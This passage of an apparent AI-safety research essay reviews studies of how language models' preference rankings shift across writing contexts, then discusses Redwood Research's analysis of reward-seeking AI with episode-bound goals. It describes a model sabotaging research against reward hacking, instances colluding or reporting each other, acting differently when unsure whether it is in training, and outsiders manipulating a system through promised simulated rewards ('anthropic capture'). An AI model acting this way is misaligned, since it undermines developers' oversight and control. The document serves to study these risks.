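Researchers can study a model's values more directly by asking it to choose between outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) did this with seven models in four areas, including religion and animals. For each model and area, it fitted a utility ranking to some of the choices and used the ranking to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average and never less than 88.9%. So a single ranking describes a model's choices within an area well, as long as the questions take the same form.

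In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether this stability survives a change of task. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, which chose either in answer to a direct question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which had "better vibes" and which had a higher life expectancy. Changing the context significantly changed the choices in 37% of comparisons. For one of the models, the figure was also 37% for changing the context, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the randomness of the model's answers.

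In the other experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes, including receiving money, preventing deaths and stopping an AI system from being shut down. The overall order hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But 60.8% of the outcomes had ranks that differed significantly between at least two contexts. For six of seven world regions, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it didn't do so for any region when given the bare question.

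Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, which compare how much a model values two outcomes. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate in the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. If we treat the contexts as centres, a model that met the condition for all centres to rank lotteries alike, U(w,c) = a(c)·v(w) + b(c), would have the same exchange rates in every context. The researchers set the utility of "no change" to 0 in every context, which removes b(c), and a(c) cancels when we divide one utility by another. For example, a model that values two outcomes at 6 and 2 in one context and at 12 and 4 in another has a rate of 3 in both. Random error explains some of the spread, since 2.47 compares the largest of five estimates with the smallest. On average, the rates in two contexts differed by a factor of 1.55 for a typical pair of outcomes.

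These models were choosing between outcomes, so doubts about whether an action would work can't explain the changes as easily as they explain the controller's behaviour. But a model writing a Reddit post may choose what it thinks would appear in such a post. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in preferences from a change in what the model thinks the user expects. Either way, developers can't assume a ranking measured in one context will hold in another. This includes rankings from bare questions, which differed from the rest more than those from any other context except Reddit posts.

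### Goals about the current episode

A system that receives rewards in training may come to value reward itself. If it wants reward "on the current episode", its goal is indexical. Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward with the current action. Two instances of the same model can therefore store the same goal and still want different things, because each wants reward on its own episode. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that one such instance would report another's misbehaviour if it earned a reward for doing so. Instances that wanted reward for every instance of the model would have a reason to work together, which could make them more dangerous.

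It is unclear which kind of goal training produces. One argument for the indexical kind is that training may make instances compete with each other. If it does, an instance that gives up its own reward to help the others will score worse, so training will tend to remove this behavior. A second argument starts from how the Assistant character may form. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests that language models learn from text to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. One could argue that this character will inherit people's concern with their own situation.

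Alex Meinke, who has studied scheming, disagrees with both arguments. He thinks learning from text could equally favour goals about something in the real world. He cites, as only mild evidence, an experiment in which a model that had learned to value reward tried to sabotage research on preventing reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score) so that future instances could get reward more easily. He finds the argument from competition plausible, but points out that agents also learn to give parts of a task to copies of themselves, or to continue from a summary of their earlier work. This encourages an agent to identify with its other instances, and he expects such tasks to be much more common in current training than competition.

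However, copies that work together for a shared reward belong to the same episode under Redwood Research's definition, so even an agent that cared only about the current episode would cooperate with them. The training that Meinke describes is therefore consistent with either kind of goal. Telling the goals apart would require testing whether an instance gives up its own reward to help one that is rewarded separately.

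A goal about the current episode might also come to cover far more of the future, even with its definition unchanged, if the system came to believe that its whole deployment was one long episode. Redwood Research thinks such a goal could also be replaced during deployment. "Reward" may no longer refer to anything at that point, which could prompt the system to reconsider what it wants. Alternatively, an instance with an ambitious task might pass its aims to other instances through shared memory. The essay describes its analysis as speculative.

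Redwood Research considers it plausible that a system with such a goal will act as though it is still in training if nobody tells it whether it is. If every outcome outside training is worth the same to the system, those outcomes can't affect its choice, just as the heads world can't affect an updating agent's choice in counterfactual mugging. Even a 1% chance of being in training would then determine its choice. Keeping this system uncertain about its position would therefore control it much more reliably than the same uncertainty would control the factory controller, which values outcomes both in and out of training.

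But the same sensitivity to small probabilities could let other people influence the system. They could promise to simulate it and reward it in the simulation for doing what they want. Redwood Research calls this "anthropic capture". If the system took the promise seriously, it would have to weigh those rewards against the ones its developers offer.
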